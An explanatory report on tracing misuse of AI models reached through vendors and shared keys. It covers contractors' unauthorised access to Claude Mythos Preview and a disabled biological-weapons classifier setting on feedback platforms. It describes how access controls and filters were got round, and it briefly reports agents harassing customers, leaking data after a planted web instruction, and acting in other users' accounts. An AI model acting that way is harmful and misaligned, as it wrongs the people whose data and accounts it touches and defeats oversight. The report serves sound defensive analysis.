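# Attributing misuse of frontier AI models reached through vendors, contractors and shared credentials

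## What an investigator has to establish

Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, offer access to them by many routes. A cloud platform may run a model on its own servers and sell access to thousands of customers. A data-labelling firm may pay several hundred people to converse with the model and rate its answers, and an outside evaluator may test it for dangerous abilities. When someone on one of these routes uses the model to write malware or break into a network, investigators try to trace the misuse to its source, work that security researchers call attribution. In *Untangling Attribution*, Clark and Landau (2011) use the word to mean identifying the agent responsible for an action, and they argue that the attribution problem is really several problems.

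An investigator looking into misuse of an AI model has to establish which credential the requests carried, who used it, and what that person was trying to do. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of the right to use it, such as a password.

An investigator has to establish which credential was used, who used it and for what purpose, and evidence of one may not settle the others. Suppose a company finds that every harmful request came in on a key it had issued to a data-labelling firm. The company knows which firm held the key, but sixty people may use it, and a thief could have copied it. Identifying the person still leaves the purpose open, because a request for code that scans a network for weak machines reads the same whether the sender is an intruder or a tester hired by the network's owner. Conversely, the text of a conversation can leave no doubt that somebody was planning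 a fraud but give no hint of who.

Purpose is even harder to establish when the requests come from a software agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its answers by running commands, sending messages or browsing. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) separates intentional from unintentional harm for this reason. In one of its examples, an agent instructed to stop customers from leaving discovers that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations and escalates to harassment, which its operator never asked for. In another, an agent reads an instruction that an attacker planted on a web page and begins sending out private data, so the purpose is the attacker's rather than the account holder's.

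The best evidence of purpose is usually the user's instruction, which may be missing. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) had AI models reconstruct from logs what an agent had done. On one question, with the user's request withheld, a model called Luna made one unsupported assertion in one condition and nine in another, while a second model, Sonnet, made none. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to check any account of what a user wanted against the records behind it.

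### The access chain

The access chain is the series of organisations and systems between the model and the person using it. The developer trains the model. The host, which may be the developer, a cloud platform or another provider, runs the model on its servers and receives the requests. A vendor here means an outside firm that the developer or one of its customers hires, though Chocron and colleagues use the word for the host. The vendor's workers type requests themselves or set a software agent to send them.

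A worker at a data-labelling firm might log in to the firm's platform under her own name and type a question. The platform's server then attaches the firm's key and forwards the question to the host, which checks the key, runs the model and charges the firm's account. The host's log records the firm's key and the network address of the firm's server, but not the worker's name, which stays on the platform. Clark and Landau describe the general pattern, in which A asks B for something, B calls on C to do part of it, and C does not know who A is. Normally B takes responsibility for its clients, so after a bad event C complains to B and B complains to A. That works only if B recorded which client asked for what.

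| Link | Records it normally holds | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Contracts, approved uses, the list of customers with access | Requests on another company's servers, unless that host passes them on |
| Host | Account, credential, time and network address of each request; for a while, perhaps the text | The people behind an account, and what their software did outside the request |
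| Vendor | Employment records, rosters, project assignments, platform logins, a list of who received which key | Use of its key from outside its own systems |
| Worker | Files, browser history and messages on her own devices | Other people's use of the same key |
| Software agent's operator | The agent's instructions, the commands it ran, the files it read | Who else holds the credentials the agent used |
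| Victim | Traffic, source addresses, damage | Which model, host or account was behind it |

The host and the victim hold evidence that barely overlaps. Chocron and colleagues assume a host that stores the input, output, time, session and account of every call, but even that host does not observe the agent's tools or its actions in the outside world. The victim can see the actions but not which account was used. Real hosts also differ in what they store and for how long, as *Beyond Training* (2026) documents for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

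### Keys, tokens and accounts

An account is the customer record to which a host assigns credentials, usage and bills. One account may cover a single person or a company with a thousand employees. Programs use a service through its application programming interface (API), and they send an API key, a long secret string, with each request. The customer creates the key once and stores it in a file or a program's settings. The key works until it expires or somebody revokes it.

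A session token does a similar job for a shorter time. When a person logs in with a password, the service gives her browser a token, which the browser sends with every later request so that she does not have to type the password again. A service account is an identity that an organisation creates for a program instead of a person, such as a nightly job that sends documents to a model to be summarised. The program sends its requests without a person present, and several engineers may be able to change what it does.

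The host accepts a request if its key is on the list of valid keys and has not expired. It does not check who sent the request, so an employee, a colleague who borrowed her laptop and a thief who found the key in published code all get the same result. A valid key therefore proves only that the sender had the key. As Lin notes in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, the fact that John Doe's car killed a pedestrian does not mean that John Doe was driving. A second proof of identity at login, such as a code on a phone, makes impersonation less likely, though Lin notes that someone could defeat it by holding a gun to the owner's head. It also does little after login, because anyone who copies an ordinary session token can use it.

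Software agents can also act under the wrong person's login when nobody has stolen it. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied agents that serve several people and keep a common memory, using a simulated set of apps with 99 users. In a stress test, they removed the requesting user's login for one app from the agent's memory and replaced it with another user's valid login, worded as if it were the requester's own. Each of seven agents, built on different models, then acted in the other user's account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed something there in up to 15. In one run, the agent bought the requested earbuds with the other user's saved card, and the task's official check passed the run.

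So and colleagues designed that test to be risky, not to estimate how often such mix-ups occur. When they put the requester's own login next to the other user's, misuse by two of the agents fell from 31 runs in 35 to one run for one agent and none for the other. For attribution, the rate matters less than the evidence in the call records. In every run with misuse, at least one call carried a genuine token for the other user's account, so an investigator who assumed the token identified the person responsible would have accused the victim.

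### Levels of attribution

Research on cyberattacks has dealt with this gap between trace and person for longer than research on AI has. Lin describes a scenario in which George, who is in Greece, attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. He routes the attack through a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who knows nothing about it. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group whose head is a friend of a Russian intelligence officer. The machine responsible is Karen's computer, or George's if investigators can trace the attack that far. The person responsible is George. The party ultimately responsible might be George alone, the crime group, Russia, China or even Greece, and Lin thinks no amount of technical evidence can settle which, because that is a question of law and policy.

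Clark and Landau make nearly the same distinctions, separating the machine, the person and an "aggregate identity" such as a state, and use "principal" for whoever is ultimately accountable. They are more hopeful than many about network addresses as a starting point. Like a street address, a network address gives a location but doesn't identify who lives there. An internet provider can often match it to a subscriber, but all the computers behind one home router share an address, and a machine in an airport lounge may hold one only briefly.

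For a hosted AI model, it is useful to treat the account as a level of attribution between the machine and the person. *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution*, a paper from the security company DomainTools, quotes a definition under which the identity an investigator finds may be a name, an account or an alias. The account is the level that a host can reach from its own records. The method of Chocron and colleagues stops there too. They define attribution in terms of the operator, but the host's search returns a session and an account. The person and then the responsible organisation are the levels above the account.

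*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels of analysis. Tactical analysis covers how an intrusion happened, operational analysis covers what the attack looked like as a whole, and strategic analysis covers who was responsible and why. Rid and Buchanan hold that attribution reduces uncertainty by degrees, rather than leaving a case either solved or unsolvable. More uncertainty tends to remain as the analysis moves from technical matters to motive, because the method of entry leaves traces on a machine, whereas a motive has to be proposed as a hypothesis and tested. When someone misuses a model, uncertainty likewise tends to grow as the investigator moves from the credential to the person who used it and then to that person's purpose.

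Access through vendors, though, reverses one part of Rid and Buchanan's account. They treat an organisation or a government as the ultimate goal, and individuals as links on the way there. In their example, the security firm CrowdStrike began with the online handle "cpyy", matched it to a man named Chen Ping, and used his photographs to find a building in Shanghai that housed a unit of the Chinese army. A host that looks up a vendor's key can identify the organisation at once from the host's own billing records, but still has to identify the individual. The evidence for that is mostly ordinary office paperwork, which the vendor keeps.

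### Detection, attribution and blame

Detecting misuse means noticing that it has happened, which is possible even when attribution fails. Chocron and colleagues recount that during the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, staff detected and contained the attack but had no standard way to tell from the traffic that the model behind it was OpenAI's.

How far up the levels an investigator must go depends on the decision. Clark and Landau point out that a defender in the middle of an attack needs to identify machines to block them, and that blocking the wrong one for a few minutes does little harm. A host in a similar position can revoke a key within the hour without knowing who used it. If two hundred people share the key, revoking it also stops their work, which is a strong reason to delay. Dismissing a worker or prosecuting someone requires identifying the person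 responsible. An FBI official told Landau that in attribution "you're not looking for a computer; you're looking for a person", and that tracing network traffic does not prove a case beyond a reasonable doubt.

Lin separates the question of who did what from the question of who is to blame. To establish legal responsibility, a domestic court requires a preponderance of the evidence in a civil case and proof beyond a reasonable doubt in a criminal one. The same roster and login records might therefore be enough for a developer to win damages from a vendor but not enough to convict the vendor's employee. Identifying the employee also does not settle who is to blame, because she may have followed a supervisor's orders, or her employer may have broken its contract by giving everybody the same key. A court would decide that from the contract and the law, and the logs would be only part of the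 evidence.

### An invented example: 200 workers and one key

This case and its numbers are invented. Three data-labelling firms employ 200 workers on contracts for the same developer, which hosts its own model. The workers all use one API key, which a small program on each worker's computer sends with every request. At 2:10 one afternoon, somebody uses the key to get help breaking into a company's network.

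An investigator can measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely candidates. If all 200 workers are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and each halving of the list removes one bit.

| Record | Who holds it | Workers left | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request log showing the shared key | Host | 200 | 7.6 |
| Shift roster | The three firms | 40 | 5.3 |
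| Office network address | Host; the firm or its internet provider confirms it | 12 | 3.6 |
| Text of the request, set against project assignments | Host has the text, the firm the assignments | 3 | 1.6 |
| Login to the labelling platform | Company that runs the platform | 1 | 0 |

An investigator can use the shift rosters to rule out everyone who was off shift. The result is wrong if two workers swapped shifts without telling anyone, if the host's clock and the roster use different time zones, or if a worker left a software agent running when she went home. All three firms also have to supply their rosters. If one firm with 60 workers refuses, all 60 stay on the list, and if the other two firms had 28 people on shift between them, the list has 88 names instead of 40.

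The host's log shows that the request came from the address of a particular office, where 12 of the 40 were working. This step can fail because somebody at home who connects through the office network also appears to be in the office. If the requests had passed through the labelling platform's server, the host would have only that server's address, and the platform would have to supply the worker's. An address that belonged to none of the offices would suggest that the key had leaked and that the list of 200 was the wrong list.

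The subject of the request can narrow the search further, if the host still has the text. The request borrowed material from a network security project, to which 3 of the 12 people belonged. This inference is weaker than the drop from 12 to 3 suggests, because a worker who meant harm would have good reason to use a colleague's project as cover, and would then be among the nine people cleared at this step.

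The platform's login record shows that only one of the three was logged in at ten past two. Someone else may still have made the request, because she may have lent out her login or left a shared computer without logging out. If the platform had recorded the login used for each request, the investigator could have had her name from the start, but the same two doubts would remain.

Zero bits means that one name is left on the list, but that name may be wrong. Suppose each of the four steps has a 5% chance of ruling out the real user, independently of the others. The chance that the real user is still on the list after all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so in nearly one case in five the procedure has ruled out the real user and may still end with a single name. The 5% is made up, and the steps may not be independent, since one person who set out to deceive could defeat several of them together.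 Rid and Buchanan warn against "faux-precision" in formal models of cyber conflict, and the same warning applies to the bits here. They measure how much each record would narrow the search if it were accurate, and an investigator has to find out separately whether it is.

Identifying the worker also doesn't establish why she made the request. Her project was about network security, and the request may have been part of it. To find out, the investigator would need the task instructions from that afternoon, any messages between the worker and her supervisor, and the worker's explanation, none of which the host has.

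## Contractors' access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

A case much like the invented one arose in April 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a private online group was using the model through a contractor's access. In August, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had obtained an API key that gave access to Mythos Preview. The two reports probably describe the same incident, but this is an inference.

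### From the announcement to the Risk Report

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on Tuesday, 7 April 2026. That date appears on its safety assessment of the model, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), and agrees with a Bloomberg story from the following day, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Access ran through Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies use the model to find weaknesses in their own products. Members included Apple, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, along with about 40 other organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Fortune had reported the model's existence before the announcement, after a security lapse left details in a publicly accessible database, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s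 AI model Mythos*.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Its reporters relied on documentation they had seen and on one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, the forum was a channel on the chat service Discord whose members gather information about unreleased AI models.

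Later accounts are less precise about when the group gained access. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, puts it "just days after" the limited release, whereas Bloomberg's source put it on the same day. This small difference affects the explanation, because a group that got in within hours must have had most of what it needed beforehand.

Anthropic responded that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity extended beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, SiliconANGLE reported on 22 April. The group still had access when Bloomberg's story came out, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

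Anthropic gave more detail on 14 August in its second Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers its models pose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the fullest account of the relevant passage. After a tip from an outsider in April, Anthropic found that a few people working for data-labelling vendors had obtained an API key through a flaw and used models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, and it gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day.

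A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the flaw was in a data collection platform and that the access occurred in the vendor environment rather than through the production API, which Anthropic's ordinary customers use.

Anthropic contained the access within ninety minutes of learning about it, which is fast. But the contractors had already been able to reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and an outsider had to point this out. The quick containment also does not imply that the people using the model were identified quickly.

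### Two descriptions of the credential

To use a hosted model without permission, a person needs a credential that the host accepts and the address or name under which the model runs. According to press reports, the contractor supplied the credential and the group guessed the address. The Next Web reported that the group based its guess on its knowledge of how Anthropic formats the web addresses of its other models.

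Part of that familiarity came from a data leak at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to produce AI training data. In late March 2026 Mercor reportedly lost a large amount of internal data in an attack through LiteLLM, a software package it used. According to a Verge article reposted by techyes (2026), the leak included information about other Anthropic models, which helped the group make what Bloomberg called "an educated guess about the model's online location". Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that a different group had taken the data from Mercor.

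According to the press reports, Mercor's leak gave the group a clue to where the model was, and the contractor provided the permission to use it. The reports don't identify Mercor as the vendor whose environment Anthropic was investigating, though the headlines could give that impression. If the leaked information was publicly available, as The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes it, many people could have made the same guess about the model's location, so the leak is of little use for attribution. Any wrong guesses might be more useful. A host that keeps records of failed requests could search for a run of requests for models that don't exist and see which credential sent them.

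The April coverage differs on which credentials were used. SiliconANGLE and The Decoder both describe the credentials of a forum member who did contract work, which SiliconANGLE specifies as evaluating Anthropic's models. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* instead describes unauthorised users exploiting shared accounts and API keys at vendors that had access for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). All three outlets were retelling Bloomberg's story, so the agreement between SiliconANGLE and The Decoder is not independent confirmation, and Hackread may have misreported this detail.

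| | Press reports, April | Accounts of the Risk Report, August |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | A contractor's own access; in Hackread, shared accounts and API keys | An API key obtained through a flaw in a data collection platform |
| Finding the model | A guess, helped by data leaked from Mercor | Not described |
| People | A handful of forum members, one of them a contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
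| Models | Mythos Preview and, according to Bloomberg's source, other unreleased ones | Mythos Preview and others outside the contractors' assigned work |
| Duration | From 7 April, and continuing when Bloomberg published | Several weeks, about two of them with Mythos Preview reachable |

The two descriptions can be reconciled. A contractor with a legitimate login to the platform could have found the flaw, taken the key, and then worked out the name of a model it gave access to. Someone describing this to a reporter might well call it using the contractor's access. But this is a guess, and nobody has published evidence for it.

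What went wrong depends on which version is right. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the breach "just required a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". If the key came from a flawed platform, his account leaves out a step, and stricter control over who holds a login would have fixed only part of the problem. Dempsey (2026), in *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*, relays broader advice that companies should review API keys, model addresses and the removal of departing contractors as strictly as they do for their main production systems.

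### Whether it was one incident

The Next Web covered both the contractors in the Risk Report and the Discord group but does not connect them. Neither does the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, nor the blogger thezvi's (2026) section-by-section review, *Anthropic Risk Report*. Treating the two as one incident relies on the match between dates and details.

The two accounts match well. In both, contractors reached Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems in April 2026, and they reached other models too. The fourteen days from 7 April to 21 April fit "roughly two weeks". Anthropic had also told the press it was investigating the Discord group, and its Risk Report covered February to July. If the group had been a separate case, the report should have included a second incident involving the same restricted model, but the three accounts describe only one. This last argument is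 weaker because Anthropic redacted parts of the report and put minor incidents in an appendix.

Some details match less closely. Bloomberg described a group with one contractor. The Risk Report describes several contractors at more than one vendor, though Anthropic's April statement mentioned one vendor environment. The August accounts don't mention the forum members who were not contractors. Anthropic may have counted only the people it could identify, or several contractors may have found the same flaw, with the Discord group as only one set of users.

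The outside tip may have been Bloomberg's request for comment, or somebody may have written to Anthropic earlier. An early tip would be hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because Anthropic closed the route on the day it learned of it, and Bloomberg's source said the group was still using the model two weeks after the announcement. If there was only one incident, the tip probably arrived around 21 April, unless the group had a second way in. The count of fourteen days also assumes that the vendors' platform first offered Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, but vendors may have had it sooner for testing.

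There was probably only one incident, and what follows proceeds on that basis. If there was more than one, the conclusions about the credential would change most, because the flaw and the API key would then involve different people from the Discord group.

### What the credential could show

If the contractor used a personal login, the platform would have a name for each session, leaving only the question of who else had the password. If the contractors instead copied a key that the platform itself used to call Anthropic's models, the key would narrow the search only to everyone on the platform. The August accounts do not establish whose key it was.

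The requests might still have stood out because the contractors were using models outside their assigned work. Anyone who compared the host's log with the vendors' project assignments could have seen requests for Mythos Preview from people with no reason to make them. That comparison is difficult because, as is common, the host has the log and the vendor has the assignments. Since the route stayed open for several weeks, either nobody was making the comparison or it missed these requests. A simpler safeguard is a key that works only for the models its holder needs, so that requests for other models are refused and recorded.

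The network address would have helped if the contractors used the key from home, and less if their requests went through the vendor's servers. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* places the access in the vendor environment, which suggests that the requests went through the vendor's servers, but that phrase could describe several arrangements.

### The people

Anthropic confirmed that contractors at data-labelling vendors were responsible. To establish this, it almost certainly had to match the activity to particular workers or hear from someone who knew them. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic has their names. The accounts do not name the vendors or mention any dismissals or criminal charges.

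The forum members are harder to identify than the contractor. The vendor has the contractor's employment record, project and probably an identity document on file, but a friend on Discord who used the same access has only a username. If the contractor typed in requests for the friend or passed on the key, all of the activity would appear in the host's records under the contractor's credential. Bloomberg's "handful" is the only public figure for the size of the group, and it comes from the group's side.

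A Verge report reposted by techyes (2026) identifies that one source as a member of the group and a contractor for Anthropic. If so, the source was unusually well placed to know how the group got in, and the fear of reprisal would make sense. The public evidence on who used the model would then come from a participant who chose to talk, with no log evidence to check it against.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also interviewed David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, who estimated that thousands of people across the Glasswing companies probably had legitimate access. He thought this made a leak nearly inevitable. His figure is a guess, but it suggests that without the tip, thousands of people would have been possible sources of any misuse of Mythos Preview, in addition to the vendors' workers.

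### The claim that nobody used it for hacking

Bloomberg's source said the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks. In The Decoder's retelling, the members gave it harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and in Hackread's they only wanted to try out new models. The source gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence.

A live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model. It would take some effort to fake, and Anthropic's disclosure in August makes a fake even less likely. But the demonstration shows only what the model did while a reporter was watching, and the claim is about everything the group did over two weeks. Screenshots are limited in the same way, because they show only the conversations that somebody chose to capture.

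A small sample of the group's conversations is weak evidence that none were about breaking into computers. Suppose, hypothetically, that the group had held 500 conversations with the model, 10 of them on that subject, and a reporter saw 20 picked at random. The chance that the reporter saw none of the 10 is about 66%. If a source picked the 20 to hide those 10, the chance would be 100%.

The source also had reasons to play down the harm, particularly if they were the contractor whose access the group had used. Even an honest member might not know what the others had been doing, because when a few people share one credential, each has firsthand knowledge only of their own requests and can only repeat what the others have told them.

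The accounts give two explanations for why the group avoided offensive tasks. One is that its members only wanted to play with a new model. The other, from SiliconANGLE, is that they avoided these tasks "reportedly to evade detection". Both could be true of different members. People who only want to play with the model will remain harmless even if nobody is watching, but those who hold back for fear of Anthropic's monitoring may stop doing so once they think they have evaded it.

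Transcripts would be a much better test of the claim than the source's word. According to thezvi, Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. But the incident appears in the part of the Risk Report on chemical and biological weapons. It belongs there because Mythos Preview was running on this route without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, as other models had on the same platforms for eleven months. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that offensive hacking has no separate chapter. A reviewer reading the logs for biology would probably notice an attack on a company's network, but the accounts include no finding on whether one occurred.

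Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), published in September, covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. All the cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic wrote that it had found no malicious activity on Mythos. The period covered includes April, so the statement gives some support to the source's claim, and it comes from a company that holds the transcripts. The strength of that support depends on whether the investigators searched the vendors' traffic as well as the production API, which is unclear from the statement. The statement is also consistent with the source's account of the incident, because unauthorised use of the model to build a website would not count as malicious activity.

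The claim that no hacking took place is plausible but so far unproven. No victim has come forward in these accounts, though a victim might not know that Mythos Preview was involved.

### No evidence of wider impact

By 22 April, the day after Bloomberg's story and with the investigation still open, Anthropic had said that there was "no indication" of activity beyond the vendor. The Next Web put the same point as "no evidence of impact to its core systems". The strength of this evidence depends on how thorough the search was. If Anthropic had already examined every system the key could reach, finding nothing would be strong evidence that the activity had not gone beyond the vendor. So early in an investigation, it could mean only that the first checks had found nothing. The lack of alerts in the preceding weeks is not reassuring, because Anthropic's monitoring also raised none while the contractors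 were using the model.

By August Anthropic could say more definitely that nobody had taken model weights (the files of numbers that make up the trained model), reached customer data or broken into the core networks, The Next Web reports. These claims concern specific systems with their own access records, and Anthropic had had months to check them. They therefore deserve more trust than the April statement, though they still rest on the company's own investigation.

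They also leave out what answers the users collected. thezvi thinks biological weapons are an unlikely use and worries far more about distillation, which here means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model on them. Elsewhere in the Risk Report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the model trained on them really improves. Collecting 10,000 transcripts in two weeks would take about 700 a day, which is more than a few hobbyists would type but normal for a program. A count of the requests sent with the key would help a great deal in judging whether the users did this. Anthropic must have been able to make that count if it reviewed the logs, but none of the three accounts of its report gives a figure.

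Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, though Hackread noted at the time that there was no confirmed evidence of this. The Risk Report confirms that the contractors used more than one model outside their assigned work, but it is still unknown whether any of them besides Mythos Preview was unreleased.

Lindner went much further, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that if "some random Discord online forum" had got in, then China already had too. He may be right that a capable intelligence service would get in, but he offered no evidence that one had. The Discord group's success shows that people with modest means could get access through vendors. To learn whether anyone else did, Anthropic would have to account for every request made with the key during those weeks, including any from people the contractors had never met.

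## Eleven months of unrecorded warnings on human feedback platforms

From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). These were the classifiers missing from the contractors' route to Mythos Preview. Roughly 50,000 people had access through the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had kept transcripts that it could search afterwards, but no classifier warning about this traffic reached a reviewer at the time.

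### How paid workers reach the models

On a human feedback platform, paid workers converse with a model. They may see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer then trains the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use it, according to an article on the AI Now Institute's website.

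Anthropic left the vetting of these workers to outside vendors. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that many of the vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". A worker who only rates a fixed set of answers has little chance of getting anything dangerous out of a model, but the vast majority of the 50,000 could hold open-ended conversations.

CB-1 is one of Anthropic's categories for chemical and biological risk. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of those categories, says a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-1 covers existing kinds of weapon, while CB-2 covers novel ones. A CB-1 threat actor is therefore presumably someone with modest training who wants to make a known weapon.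 If a vendor couldn't keep such a person out, it was very unlikely to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

Better screening would have helped only partly. Identity checks confirm an applicant's name and criminal record checks find past convictions, but neither reveals what the applicant plans to do with the model. The classifiers were supposed to work even when the vendor had hired someone who planned to misuse it.

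### One setting for blocking and recording

A classifier is an automated filter that labels requests or answers as harmful. In a post about its later model Fable 5, Anthropic describes training a biology classifier from a written list of allowed and disallowed content. The classifier is meant to catch both harmful requests and "dual-use" ones, which could serve either legitimate research or a weapon. When it catches something, it can block the answer, and can also record a flag so that staff can investigate the account later.

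On the feedback platforms, a setting intended only for internal use switched off both blocking and recording. Flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", according to a passage quoted by The Next Web. The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) describes the setting as a switch for internal testing. Anthropic presumably had a good reason for such a switch, since researchers can't study how a model answers harmful questions if a filter keeps interrupting, but they didn't need the flags to go unrecorded. The commentary recommends recording flagged traffic whether or not blocking is on. If Anthropic had set the system up that way, the workers would have received the same answers, but staff would have had a dated list of suspicious requests to follow up.

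The fault also weakened other safeguards that were supposed to be separate. Anthropic's plan for its stronger safeguards lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls as different layers, which protect best when they fail independently. Here, a single setting stopped the classifiers from blocking and also left later reviewers without flags to review. According to *CB Threat Models*, the access controls were meant to cover exemptions from the classifiers. Yet about 50,000 people whom Anthropic had not vetted were in effect exempt.

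A fault like this is easy to overlook because a filter that has stopped recording leaves the same log as one that has found nothing. Counting flags by source might have exposed it. Anthropic's later search flagged 1,197 transcripts from the period, or more than 100 a month, so zero flags from a large source of traffic should have looked odd. The comparison is rough because the later search used a different model and probably a different threshold. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* also suggests periodically sending a filter something it ought to catch. Sending one such message a week through a vendor's login could have exposed the fault within days of its appearance in May 2025.

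### The retrospective review

Anthropic began its review by instructing Claude Sonnet 5, one of its general-purpose models, to flag harmful biological content in every message that people had typed during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, leaving 440.

All but 62 of the 440 came from red-teaming, in which workers try to get harmful answers out of a model so that the developer can find its weaknesses. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random.

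| Source of flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff, according to The Next Web |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| Red-teaming | 378 | 30, if the sample came from this group |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

They found no clearly concerning misuse, but did find what Anthropic called a handful of potentially dual-use conversations. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes the result more strongly, as no misuse that gave attackers actionable assistance. That is a claim about how useful the model's answers were to an attacker, so the weaker wording is safer to rely on.

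The result for the 62 has no sampling error, because staff read every one, but it depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary workers had held five harmful conversations. If the model had a 50% chance of catching each one, it would miss all five about 3% of the time. If that chance were 10%, it would miss all five 59% of the time. The accounts of the review don't include a catch rate. Both calculations assume that the misses are independent, which would be wrong if one careful person wrote all five conversations in the same roundabout way.

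Searching the human turns can miss a message such as "what comes after that?", which is harmless by itself but dangerous because of the answer before it. This matters little if Sonnet 5 was given each turn in the context of the whole conversation, but The Next Web does not specify whether it was.

The review also excluded the 757 transcripts because of who had sent them. That makes sense in a check on vendors' workers, but it means the review would not find an Anthropic employee who was misusing the model.

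### What a sample of 30 supports

If none of the 30 transcripts picked at random from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts was concerning, the 95% upper bound on the concerning share is about 9.5%, or roughly 35 transcripts. If a fraction *p* were concerning, the chance that a random sample of 30 would include none of them is about (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%.

The true number of concerning transcripts could easily be zero, because the bound is only an upper limit. But it is a loose limit for a subject in which one bad case could matter a great deal. To rule out even four concerning transcripts with the same confidence, staff would have had to read about 200. At ten minutes a transcript, one person could have read all 378 in 63 hours, which is not much work after an eleven-month failure.

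The calculation assumes that the staff drew the 30 transcripts from the 378 flagged ones. This is the natural reading, since they were working through flagged material, but The Next Web reports only that they chose 30 red-teaming transcripts at random. If they drew from all red-teaming transcripts, including those Sonnet 5 had not flagged, the 9.5% would apply to that larger group, and the sample might include few or no flagged transcripts.

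Another uncertainty is that The Next Web does not say whether the handful of dual-use conversations were among the 62 or the 30. If three of them were among the 30, the upper bound on the share of dual-use conversations in the red-teaming group would be nearly a quarter.

Even on the most favourable reading, the 9.5% covers only transcripts that the model flagged and leaves out any harmful conversations among the millions of exchanges that nobody read.

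### Harmful requests as part of the job

The sample also helps only if a reader can recognise a concerning transcript, which is especially hard in red-teaming. Anthropic wrote in a footnote, relayed by The Next Web, that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The vendor would then have been paying this person to make the same requests they wanted answered for their own purposes. Their transcripts would have been among the 378, of which staff read at most about 8%, rather than the 62 that staff read in full.

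An investigator normally infers purpose from what someone asks and how they ask it. A customer who requests instructions for growing a dangerous bacterium, gets a refusal, and then rewords the request twenty times as fiction or as a safety manual has given strong evidence of bad intent. But a good red-teamer does the same thing as part of the job, so an honest worker is about as likely to behave this way as a malicious one, and the behaviour hardly helps to tell them apart.

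If two red-teamers on the same project send the same twenty messages and receive the same answers, they submit identical transcripts, even if one of them also copies the answers into a notebook. Neither Anthropic nor the vendor can see the notebook.

The vendor's task instructions could help to distinguish such workers by showing whether the subject was part of the assignment and how many attempts it called for. Someone who got the harmful answer and then kept asking where to buy the equipment, or how to adapt the method to a spare bedroom, would have gone beyond what most tests require. This would not be conclusive, because a thorough tester might want to know how far the model would go, but it would give a reviewer better grounds for suspicion than the text alone.

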